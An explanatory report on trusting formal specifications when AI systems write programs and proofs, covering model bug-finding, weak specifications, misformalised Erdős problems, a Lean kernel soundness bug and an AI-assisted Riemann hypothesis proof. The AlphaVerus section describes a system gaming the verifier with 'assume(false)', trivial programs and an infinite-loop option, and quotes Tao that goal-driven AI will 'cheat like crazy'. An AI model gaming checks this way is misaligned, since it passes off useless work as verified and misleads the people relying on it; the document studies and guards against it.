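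A program has a logic bug if it breaks one of its invariants, the rules it is supposed to follow. Often nobody has written these rules down. An automated tool can easily detect a crash, but it can't detect a wrong answer without some statement of what the right answer is. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) tested whether language models can work out a program's invariants themselves.

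According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, the researchers used 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database SQLite, eight in image-png, a library for reading and writing images, three in the compression program zstd, and one in Brotli, another compression program. The model received the unrepaired source code and submitted up to 1,000 inputs per run. The researchers counted a bug as found if an input produced different results in the faulty and repaired versions.

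In the blind trials, the model had only the source code and had to infer the violated invariant. In the informed trials, the researchers supplied it. They compared four methods:

- In agentic code review, the model reads the code, guesses where it might be wrong, and tests the guess.
- In an informal correctness proof, the model argues without a proof checker that the code respects its invariants. A step that it can't justify may point to a bug.
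- Fuzzing runs the program on large numbers of generated inputs, here with a model's help.
- Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and uses a solver to find values that lead to a particular result. Here, a model directed the search.

Each method had three runs per bug, and a bug counted once however many runs found it. These are the results for Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models:

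| Method | Bugs found when the model inferred the rule | Bugs found when researchers supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The count of 2 for symbolic execution understates the model's performance. The model spotted 13 bugs while reading the code for that trial, but the engine confirmed only two.

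With informal proofs, Mythos 5 missed 13 of the 21 bugs when it had to infer the rule and none when it was given the rule. Once it had the right property, it could nearly always work out how the code violated it. Anthropic's researchers name "forming the hypothesis given only the source code" as a continuing challenge. In the benchmarks, too, models had more trouble producing the right statement than their reasoning skill would suggest.

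But supplying the rule also shows the model where to look. A database like SQLite has to obey a huge number of rules and obeys nearly all of them, and the researchers supplied the one it broke. Suppose the rule for an image library is that every row of pixels has the width stated at the start of the file. A model given this rule can go straight to the code that handles row widths. Supplying the rule also reveals that there is a mistake to find. People who write a specification in advance don't know which rule the code will break, so they would have to write down all the rules, and the model would then have to check the code against each one.

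The improvement from 8 to 21 therefore probably overstates what a good specification would contribute by itself. Researchers could separate the two effects by putting the violated rule among many rules that the code obeys. If the model still found nearly all the bugs, most of the improvement would come from having the right property.

The blind scores also understate how often models inferred a correct rule. The trials turned up 316 other bugs, all in old versions of the programs. The researchers used a language model to confirm them and remove duplicates. Maintainers already knew about or had fixed 189 of them, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127. A model that found one of these bugs in a blind run had correctly inferred some rule, but it got no credit because the rule was not the one the researchers had in mind.

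No one graded the rules themselves, either. The researchers assumed that a model had reasoned correctly about the invariant if its input exposed the bug. A model could also have found such an input by luck, but this was probably rare, because fuzzing found nothing in the blind trials.

### Could the models have remembered the bugs?

In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The newer models' improvement could come from better reasoning or from better recall of training data, which may have included descriptions of the bugs because all 21 were public.

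To test whether the models remembered the bugs, the researchers asked nine models about each bug without showing them the code, and also asked about bugs they had made up. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none of the real bugs. Sonnet 5 seemed to recall three, but it reported remembering the invented bugs about as often. Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, and at most one of the eleven disclosed after that.

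Nine of the bugs were ones that no model recognized from memory. In blind code review, Sonnet 4.5 found none of these nine, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. Memory alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although nine bugs is a small sample.

Mythos 5.2 did much better on the other twelve bugs, finding ten. Memory may have helped, but those twelve may simply have been easier. Opus 4.5 also did better on them, finding four, although it recalled none of the 21. The recall test could also miss some memories, because a model that can't describe a bug when asked might still recognize the faulty code.

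The researchers also looked for new bugs, which no model could have memorized. Using code review, they found a flaw in Caliptra, a security component for chips, that could let it run unverified firmware, and another in macOS that could give a local user full control of the machine. Using informal proofs, they found more than 100 bugs in the part of the Linux kernel that checks whether small programs called eBPF programs are safe to run, and several dozen in the Rust compiler. One of the Rust bugs let a program access memory it had already freed, even though the program was written entirely in safe Rust.

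Not all of these successes show that models can infer unwritten rules. The guarantee that safe Rust never accesses freed memory is one of the best-known facts about the language, so the model didn't have to be told this rule or work it out from the compiler's code.

### Typical errors

Many faulty specifications begin with an ambiguous request. Lahiri's example is "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For [1,2,3,2,4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1,2,3,4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1,3,4]. A model writing the specification picks one reading, usually the more common one, and the resulting formula doesn't show that another was possible.

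Other specifications leave out a clause, as GPT-4's did for the shared-elements task. This is easy to do even in an example meant to show how to avoid ambiguity. For a user who wants [1,3,4], Lahiri gives a postcondition with two parts:

- Every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input.
- Every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result.

This correctly rejects [1,2,3,4], because 2 occurs twice in the input. But it accepts [1,1,3,4], because the first part counts how often a number occurs in the input, and neither part counts how often it occurs in the result. A program meant to remove duplicates could therefore add one and still pass.

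A model given a program may also write a specification that describes the program's method instead of its purpose. Yang and colleagues warn against translating Python line by line into Rocq for this reason. For the exercise about every third item, such a specification would list the steps of one sorting method. It may be too strong, because it requires other programmers to follow details nobody asked for. It is also about as hard to read as the program, so a person gains little by checking it instead of the program.

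The effect is worse when the program is wrong. In Lahiri's example, the code that a model typically writes for "remove duplicates" keeps one copy of each number. If a model writes the specification from that code, the specification may well require every number in the input to occur exactly once in the result. The proof then succeeds, but a user who wanted [1,3,4] still gets [1,2,3,4].

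## What happens when an AI system searches for anything that satisfies a flawed specification?

A programmer given the earlier sorting specification, which requires only that the output be in order, will probably write a proper sorting program anyway, because programmers know what sorting is for. The gap in the specification then does no harm and may go unnoticed for years.

An automated search proposes programs with proofs, runs the proof checker on each, and stops at the first pair the checker accepts. A program that returns the empty list is much easier to verify than insertion sort, so the search may well find the empty-list program first.

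### A small model

Suppose the search draws candidates at random, where a candidate is a program together with its proof. A share c of the candidates meets both the requirement and the specification. A share w meets only the specification. The checker rejects all the others, so it accepts a random candidate with probability c + w, and the first accepted candidate is wrong with probability

w / (c + w)

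In this table the flaw in the specification stays the same, with w at 0.1%, and only the difficulty of the task changes:

| Share that is right (c) | Average number of draws until one passes | Chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1% |
| 1% | 91 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 909 | 91% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% |

A flaw that hardly matters on an easy task can therefore lead to a wrong program on a hard one. The last row describes an impossible task. A person would eventually give up on it, but a long enough search returns a wrong program.

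More computing power doesn't improve these odds. When c is 0.01%, a search limited to 100 draws finds nothing about 90% of the time, and the user learns that the task is hard. A search with 10,000 draws almost always finds something that satisfies the specification, but the result is wrong 91% of the time.

The model assumes undirected sampling, in which each draw is independent of the requirement and of earlier failures. Language models do not sample this way. Because they are trained on a great deal of human code, they propose ordinary sorting programs far more often than empty lists, which raises c relative to w. But a system that learns from whatever the checker accepts can drift towards candidates that are easy to prove, which raises w.

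### Verified programs that do nothing useful

Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024), in *AlphaVerus*, observed this drift. Their system uses a language model to translate verified Dafny programs, including the specifications, into Verus, a verification tool for Rust. Accepted translations become examples in the prompts for later rounds, so a trivial one can lead to many more. The researchers built a filter with three parts to remove them:

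- A list of text patterns catches features that switch off checking, such as "assume(false)", after which every proof succeeds.
- A language model repeatedly compares the translation with the Dafny original, and the system rejects the translation if enough of these comparisons find a mismatch.
- An "exploit" model receives only the specification and tries to satisfy it with a very simple program, such as one that returns an empty array. If Verus accepts any of its 32 attempts, the system discards the translation.

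One specification in the paper, for a program that removes duplicates from a sorted list, shows what the exploit model can and can't catch. It has three postconditions: the result is strictly increasing, every number in the result is in the input, and every number in the input is in the result. If a translation lost the third, a program that returns an empty array would pass, and the exploit model would probably find it at once. If it lost the second, a program could ignore its input and return all 4,294,967,296 of the 32-bit integers in ascending order. That program is nearly as simple, but less likely to occur to anyone. No trivial program would reveal that a bank's specification doesn't require same-day transactions to stay in their original order, because any program that passes still has to sort the transactions.

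When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the filter and ran the system on 100 programs, one translation used "assume(false)" at first, but soon all of them did, and the number of correct translations stopped growing. Blocking that statement led to other tricks, including trivial specifications and a rarely used debugging option that allows infinite loops, which works because a program that never finishes never returns a wrong answer. In the full run, with the filter on, the system collected 247 accepted translations and 579 examples of a trivial program satisfying a specification, though several of these examples may share a specification.

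The mathematician Terence Tao said of this behaviour in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that AI systems with a goal "will cheat like crazy" to achieve it. The random search in the model also returns wrong programs, though it has no intent to cheat.

Engineers can forbid shortcuts such as "assume(false)" because a verification language has only a few of them. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues did this in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a large test in which language models had to write both programs and proofs from formal specifications. A script rejected known shortcuts, and the models could not edit the specifications, so they couldn't replace a difficult postcondition with "true". The researchers then inspected five random successes for each combination of verification language and source, and found no further cheating.

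Bursuc and colleagues found that about 9% of the specifications behind the inspected successes were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from other languages. When a Dafny specification was weak, the models sometimes gave a trivial solution. Bursuc and colleagues count this as correct behaviour, which is fair, since the models had only the specification to work from.

The 9% is the share of successes with weak specifications, not the share with wrong programs, because a model can satisfy a weak specification with a correct program. Weak specifications are also easier to satisfy, so they are more common among successes than in the benchmark as a whole. Suppose 5% of specifications are so weak that models always succeed on them. If the models succeed on 82% of the rest, as they roughly did in Dafny, the weak ones make up 6% of the successes. If they succeed on only 27% of the rest,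 as in Lean, the weak ones make up 16%.

The researchers reported one set of 4,006 Lean tasks separately because its specifications were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38% of these tasks, compared with 18% of the other Lean tasks. Weak specifications may not explain the whole gap, since the two sets differ in other ways. The risk of weak specifications is still a reason to distrust a high score on a benchmark whose specifications nobody has inspected.

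### Problems that Erdős may not have meant

Mathematics has the same difficulty, with the statement of a theorem in place of the specification. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI agent on the 700 that the website then listed as open. Its answers were in ordinary language, so mathematicians took the place of the proof checker. They reached a definite verdict on 200 answers:

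- 137 were wrong.
- 50 were correct answers to a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one.
- 13 were correct answers to the intended question, although 9 of these repeated or located solutions that already existed.

Of the 63 answers with a correct argument, 50 (79%) did not solve the intended problem. This is the closest thing to a measurement of w/(c + w).

It would be a mistake to apply that figure elsewhere, because each answer concerned a different problem and an AI filter had already discarded most of the 700. Most of the misreadings occurred because nobody had given the agent the explanations on Bloom's website of which definitions it uses for terms with several accepted meanings. Better instructions might have prevented many of the 50. But in some cases the error was in the website's wording or in Erdős's own papers, so even a perfect reading of the source would have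 led to the wrong problem.

The best-known example is problem 124, which is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the powers are 1, 3, 9, 27, …; 1, 4, 16, 64, …; and 1, 7, 49, …. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of these, using each power at most once. Erdős asked this about any set of bases d for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6, which is exactly 1.

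In the harder version, from a 1996 paper that Erdős wrote with three colleagues, the sums must still be possible after someone deletes the small powers, starting with the 1s. The bases also must not all share a common factor. The easier version, from two collections of problems that Erdős published alone in 1997, keeps the 1s, and that makes a short proof possible:

1. Pick any power x in the lists that is greater than 1. By the usual formula for adding up powers, the powers of d that are smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
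2. Add this up over all the bases. Since the fractions 1/(d − 1) total at least 1, all the smaller powers together add up to at least x − 1.
3. So no power exceeds the sum of the smaller ones by more than 1. A known result, Brown's criterion, then implies that every positive whole number is a sum of distinct powers from the lists.

Without the 1s, this argument fails because the smallest powers are then 3, 4, 7 and 9, and no sum of them makes 5. It is much harder to determine whether such gaps eventually stop.

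In November 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Harmonic's AI system Aristotle on a Lean statement of the easier version, and within hours it found a proof that Lean accepted. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao as explaining that Erdős had omitted "a key hypothesis" and that nobody had noticed the consequence. In the discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Bloom said that the proof was at the level of a mathematics competition and did not appear to bear on the harder version.

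The Lean statement came from Formal Conjectures, a public library of formalised problems that Google DeepMind maintains. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about the library, reports that the statement also contained an extra hypothesis by mistake. That could have made the statement too weak in another way, but Aristotle's proof didn't use the hypothesis.

It isn't certain that Erdős meant the harder problem in 1997. Bloom thinks Erdős may have miswritten it, but points out that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument either, so perhaps Erdős and his colleagues had overlooked it. Either way, someone comparing the Lean statement with the 1997 text would have had little reason to object to the missing condition. The failure was plainer in problem 480, where, according to the mathematician John Baez, Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formalisation. For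 problem 367, Alexeev took the precaution of writing the final statement by hand and let Aristotle complete the formal proof, according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*.

### When the checker is wrong

A search can also exploit the checker, and in July 2026 one did so even though the statement was correct. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The conjecture takes only a few lines of Lean to state correctly, but nobody has proved or disproved it.

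On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that Nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs, did too.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the cause in a post-mortem, parts of which skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reproduces. The disproof exploited a bug in how Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, handled a certain kind of data type. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a release note in the Lean Language Reference, adds that Nanoda did not have the same bug. It had an unrelated one, which someone else had reported and its developers had recently fixed. Kumar had exploited both bugs in a single proof.

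A second checker protects much better against accidents than against a directed search. If wrong proofs came from undirected sampling, a proof that triggered a bug in one checker would almost never trigger an unrelated bug in another. But a person or an AI system that knows about both bugs can search for a proof that triggers both. Other bugs may exist, too. Six days before the Collatz fix, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced the repair of a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

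Still, checker bugs are easier to deal with than weak specifications. Anyone can see from a proof of "false" that the checker has failed, without knowing what Kumar wanted. One fix also protects everyone who installs the new version, and they can recheck their old proofs to find any that depended on the bug. Rechecking won't reveal a weak specification, because the checker was correct to accept the proof.

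### Using the search to find the flaws

A search that exploits a flaw in a specification also reveals it, often sooner than a human reviewer would. AlphaVerus uses an exploit model to find such flaws before anyone relies on the specification. Formal Conjectures takes the same approach with its library of 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open problems. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements, and people inspect the results. According to *Formal Conjectures*, these inspections mostly turn up errors in the statements. The project has fixed 291 such errors, including those that people found in other ways.

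Some repairs also improve the original problem. Several attempts to formalise Erdős problem 978 showed that its English wording lacked necessary conditions, such as the requirement that a certain number not be a power of two. Bloom's website now includes these conditions.

A corrected specification also applies to every later candidate with no further effort, whereas reviewers who check programs one by one have to start again with each new program. Other people can reuse the specification, too. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a set of 68 conjectures for testing AI systems, took 50 of its statements from Formal Conjectures. An AI pipeline formalised the other 18, and one of the authors compared each of those with the original problem. Mathematicians have also used statements from the library to confirm major new results, which helps because the statements existed before the proofs.

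In the model, each repair lowers w for all later searches, but on hard tasks w has to fall a long way. For example, when c is 0.01%, reducing the chance of a wrong result from 91% to 9% requires cutting w a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 0.001%.

An audit of 100 statements from an early version of the library found that, despite careful review, at least 14 did not match their sources. Seven differed slightly but were at least as hard as the intended problem, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Only those three could have let a search succeed without solving the intended problem. That is a good result for research-level mathematics, but these statements are short, and many had specialist reviewers, which most software specifications lack.

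Finding a flaw in a specification also depends on somebody being surprised by the result. When an AI system settles a decades-old problem in an afternoon, mathematicians suspect the statement and reread it, as Kevin Buzzard urged in the thread about problem 124. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures inspect every claimed solution to an open problem for the same reason. But everyone expects a sorting program to pass verification, so nobody has a reason to reread its specification when it does. A software team can compensate by giving the AI system a task that ought to fail, such as proving that a program that returns the empty list meets the specification.

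Even a repaired specification can change meaning without anyone editing it. Lean statements rely on definitions in a shared library, and *Formal Conjectures* warns that updating the library can alter a statement's meaning. The project therefore freezes numbered versions for testing. A software team can also freeze its libraries, but the environment can still change, as programmers found when arrays became too large for the 32-bit arithmetic in binary search.

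## For which tasks are specifications easiest to trust?

How easily people can trust a specification depends largely on where it comes from, how much they have to read, and how many of them can judge it.

| Task | Where the specification comes from | What a reviewer has to read | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a famous theorem | Published mathematics, often decades old | A few lines and the definitions behind them | Thousands of mathematicians |
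| Proving that a program never crashes | A rule that suits almost any program | A short test program and a model of the machine | Most programmers, except for the model |
| Building a compiler, a translation or a cryptographic protocol | A standard, a paper or an older program | A few pages to thousands of lines | Specialists |
| Building an ordinary application | Scattered documents and people's expectations | Often nothing complete | Owners and users, who may disagree |

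### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published the proof as Lean code rather than as a conventional paper. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives its length as 17,374,215 lines. "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," he wrote later, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. Messy code doesn't affect whether the proof passes the checker, but reviewers still have to read the statement of the theorem.

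The statement is about the zeta function. For a complex number s whose real part is greater than 1, the function is an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend it to all other complex numbers except 1, where it has no finite value. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, contained a formal version long before the proof existed, so nobody could have adapted it to suit the proof. In words, it is:

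For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

ζ has no value at s = 1, but a function in Lean has to return something for every input, so the library assigns ζ(1) an arbitrary value. The condition s ≠ 1 keeps that value from affecting the statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), which describes how this part of Mathlib was developed, points out that an unlucky value could have made the hypothesis trivially false. If the library had chosen 0 and the statement had not excluded s = 1, Lean's ζ would have had a zero at 1, off the critical line, and an AI system looking for a disproof could have exploited it.

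Carelessly defining ζ by the infinite sum alone would be worse. By convention, Mathlib gives a sum that doesn't converge the value 0, and this one doesn't converge when the real part of s is 1 or less. The function would then be zero throughout that region, including at 1/4 and 1/3, so the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis would be false.

Mathlib's definition of the Riemann zeta function is technical, and few readers would recognise the function from it. But Mathlib also contains proofs that its function equals the infinite sum wherever the sum converges, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, only one function on the complex numbers other than 1 has both properties. A reviewer can therefore check these two familiar facts instead of the definition.

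Reviewers also had to make sure that the 17 million lines proved this statement and not one that only looked like it. *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) had announced a Lean formalisation of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, with no missing proofs. Five minutes later, another forum user quoted a line from the code that described the zeta function as a "stub", a placeholder that a proof checker accepts like any other definition.

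The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled this out for Alpöge's proof. They wrote the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared it with the theorem in Alpöge's library and found that they were the same. One of the tools, Comparator, had not yet been seriously tested eleven months earlier, when users of Lean Zulip (2025), the community's discussion forum, were debating how to specify a theorem so that others can check whether an AI system has proved it.

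Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, checked that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the conclusion as an assumption. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), these theorems include a generalised Riemann hypothesis, but only for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians sometimes use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for a broader conjecture, which remains open.

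Head Topics reports that Sutherland also used the proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This tests the specification, in line with Reid's advice to give a specification several uses. If Mathlib's ζ were the wrong function, such a derivation would probably fail.

That leaves the proof checkers, and using more than one isn't enough. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of Lean's kernel is unlikely to be present in another, but the "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in July exploited a different bug in each of two checkers. A better reason for confidence in this case is that two of the checkers that accepted the proof come with formal proofs of their own, according to the communities' statement reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026). These show that the two checkers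 can't accept a false proof, provided that set theory is consistent.

According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two new, shorter versions of the proof on 25 November, one of about 300,000 lines and one of about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the 76,000-line version the next day. It is more than 200 times shorter than the original but proves the same statement, so nobody had to review the statement again.

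As of early December 2026, the experts who have checked the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis have full confidence in it. Neither they nor the others cited here dispute what the theorem means, but no one yet understands the whole proof. Rubinstein's explanation for mathematicians is 265 pages long and incomplete. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, and its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the institute calls the announcement historic but expects the route to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was excited by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

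Other theorems are harder to state. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recalled on Lean Zulip (2025) how the community had formalised a theorem that Peter Scholze set as a challenge. The paper took under ten lines to reduce the theorem to a concrete statement about undergraduate-level objects. The community formalised the eight-page proof of that statement in six months, but formalising the ten lines took over a year, partly because Lean lacked the definitions they used. Buzzard said he had always resisted trusting AI to formalise definitions. Even a faithful formalisation can express a problem that its author may not have meant, as with Erdős problem 124.

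### Programs that must not crash

Some requirements apply to nearly all software. For example, an image library should not crash when it opens a damaged file, especially since attackers can use some crashes to take control of the computer. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used the requirement not to crash to verify 123 open-source libraries without having to work out what each one was for.

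The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Each fuzz test contains a short function that passes generated blocks of bytes to the library. To turn the test into a specification, one keeps the function and replaces the generated blocks with a claim about all possible ones:

For every block of bytes b smaller than 64 MB, test(b) does not crash.

The number of such blocks has more than 150 million digits. Anthropic and Theorem proved claims of this form for 239 functions, or entry points. The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 750,000 per entry point (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Each claim fits on one line, but a reviewer has to know what its terms mean, as with the Riemann hypothesis.

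One such term is "crash". A C program that reads past the end of an array often keeps running and uses whatever data is there, which may include a password. Fuzzers usually catch this by adding checks that stop the program, so a formal definition of "crash" needs to cover such reads. A program that runs forever doesn't crash either, so the claim allows it unless the specification also requires the program to finish.

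The model of the environment must also be trusted. Because the proofs are about compiled code, they don't rely on the compiler being correct, but they do rely on a description of the processor. CompCert's description of the PowerPC shows how such a model can be wrong. The model also has to describe whatever the library calls, such as the memory allocator. If it assumed that memory never runs out, the proof would not cover crashes caused by running out of memory.

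The test function limits the guarantee most, because the guarantee covers only the parts of the library that the function calls, with the settings it uses. If the test for an image library opens files but never saves them, the theorem doesn't cover saving. The test functions' great advantage over a specification written for a proof is that they have already been in use. A test that immediately rejected every input would satisfy the claim vacuously, but fuzzing tools measure how much of the code a test reaches, so its maintainers would probably have noticed.

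The 239 entry points are a small part of the whole. In its own security tests, Anthropic runs its models against about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz repositories. With one attempt at each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each caused at least a basic crash in 150 to 175 cases, even though people already fuzz these projects. If the libraries with completed proofs were also the easier ones to verify, their success may not carry over to the rest.

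Anthropic and Theorem also reported finding vulnerabilities, according to Inc. Russia. As with other bug reports, people can confirm these without trusting the specification.

A specification that only requires a program never to crash does not ensure that it computes the right answer. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy it. Conversely, a program proved to produce the right output can still hit a memory error. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The fuzzer exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the unverified code that every compiled Lean program needs. The proof that the output was correct did not cover this error, but a proof about the whole compiled program would have had to.

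### Standards, papers and older programs

A specification must describe the right answer before it can require a program to compute it. For some kinds of software, someone has already written that description.

A compiler should produce a program that behaves as the source code does. A formal specification of this has to define the whole source language and the processor. But many people use those definitions, and a mistake in one is likely to conflict with existing programs and tests. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, argues that people know how to verify GCC, the compiler used to build much open-source software, and haven't done so only because the cost would be absurd.

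When someone translates a program into another language, the old program can serve as the specification, so no one has to describe what the program is for. For every input, the new version must return what the old one returned. But this means the new program has to reproduce the old one's mistakes. A faithful translation of Java's old binary search would have to fail on arrays of more than about a billion items. If the original is in C, equality may not make sense for every input, because the C standard doesn't define the result of some operations, such as signed integer overflow. The specification then needs a precondition that excludes those inputs, and the program's owner has to decide whether that is acceptable.

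Cryptographic algorithms have official standards with exact formulas and published test cases. The nonprofit Lean FRO lists a July 2026 Microsoft Research report on using Lean to verify algorithms in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. The standard still has to be translated correctly into the formal language, and in libcrux it wasn't, although a reviewer could have checked each formula against the standard.

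New protocols are described only in a research paper, which few people may have read. Succinct, a company that builds cryptographic proof systems, tried using Claude to formally verify one such protocol, VEIL. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that Claude wrote the theorem statements and key definitions as well as the proofs, under human supervision and with the VEIL paper as a reference. The protocol's designers can check such statements better than anyone, but they may assume a formula means what they intended.

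Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, shows how many separate comparisons there can be even with a paper, a formal protocol and a working program. Someone who sends a question to an AI service can't normally tell which model answered. FlashProve produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. Anthropic's team, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, proved three properties of the protocol in Lean:

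- Completeness means that the verifier accepts an honest proof.
- Soundness means that a dishonest provider has almost no chance of getting a false claim accepted.
- Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim, so a provider can keep the model's weights secret.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all agree. People have to compare the paper with the Lean statements by hand, using an interactive visualizer. A Lean theorem establishes that a slow reference verifier accepts only claims that the soundness theorem covers. The fast C++ verifier meant for everyday use gave the same answer as the reference verifier on every test proof, but no theorem shows that they always agree. The prover, which produces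 the cryptographic proofs, has no formal proof.

An error in the prover would not undermine soundness, since the verifier is meant to reject false claims from anyone, including a provider who has deliberately rewritten the prover. But a faulty prover could break the other two properties by producing proofs that the verifier rejects or by revealing something about the weights. So a customer who wants to know which model answered can concentrate on the Lean statements and the verifier, but the company that owns the weights also has to examine the prover.

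Even a perfect FlashProve would not show that the reply was true or that the model was safe. The customer also needs to know that the model in the proof is the one an evaluator tested.

The messaging app Signal has a more familiar protocol, with public documents and years of outside analysis. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool built by university researchers took half a day and less than $500 to complete a project to verify it. A similar task had taken three specialists five months. The proof took far less effort, but the comparison doesn't show how much time anyone spent deciding what to prove, and the earlier work may have already settled much of that.

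Deciding what to prove about a messaging protocol is a large part of the work. Proving that nobody else can read the messages isn't enough, because an app that never delivers a message satisfies that property. Users also expect old messages to stay secret if someone later steals their phone's keys, which is a separate property. The protocol also can't determine whether a key belongs to the friend whose name is on the screen. Signal lets two users check by comparing a number, but if they don't, the proof has to assume the key is the friend's. Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, and June Andronick, who runs the verification company Proofcraft with him, warn in the same article that automating specifications with AI can give developers a false sense of security.

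### Ordinary applications

Most software has no standard or paper to copy. Galois makes a stronger claim, that outside a few fields there is reason to believe nobody can write a precise and coherent specification at all. The essay lists what the most useful specifications have in common:

- They use fairly simple mathematics.
- They help people reason about the system.
- They describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything outside it.
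- Designers and users agree that the system should match them.
- They change little when the system does.

Compilers, cryptographic libraries and microkernels, which are also the best-known successes of formal verification, fit this list, but web browsers and word processors don't. When Galois asks clients for a specification, some send two slides and others send 7,000 pages of requirements. If the engineers find that the system contradicts the document, the client may answer that the difference doesn't matter, or that its team changed that behaviour six months ago. If the engineers and the client try to write a formal specification together, the client soon has to decide what the system should do in situations nobody had thought of, and asks how long the work will take.

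Galois spent several years trying to formalise PDF, as part of a research programme run by the US defence agency DARPA. The resulting formal specification neither describes how real PDF readers behave nor settles how they should, even though the format has a maintained standard, a huge number of example files and many working readers. People blame the reader when a file won't open, so every reader tries to repair faulty files, and each does it differently. In a large collection, most files were neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

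This is good evidence that PDF has no complete specification that everyone accepts, but weaker evidence that no precise one can exist. Each PDF reader is a program and so has an exact behaviour, and a strict specification could require readers to reject every file that departs from the standard. Such a reader would be easy to specify but hard to sell, because it would refuse files that other readers open. The obstacle is disagreement about which behaviour is right, which a better formal language wouldn't resolve.

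*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* offers a different objection. Suppose a customer asks for a web page that converts miles to kilometres and doesn't say whether to multiply by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609. If the customer is happy with whatever the AI system builds, the request was precise enough. That is right, and it explains why so much software gets by without a complete specification. But the customer has to use the page to find out whether it is good enough. Multiplying by 1.6 converts a 26.2-mile marathon to 41.9 km, nearly 300 metres short, and a runner might not notice the error for months before objecting to it.

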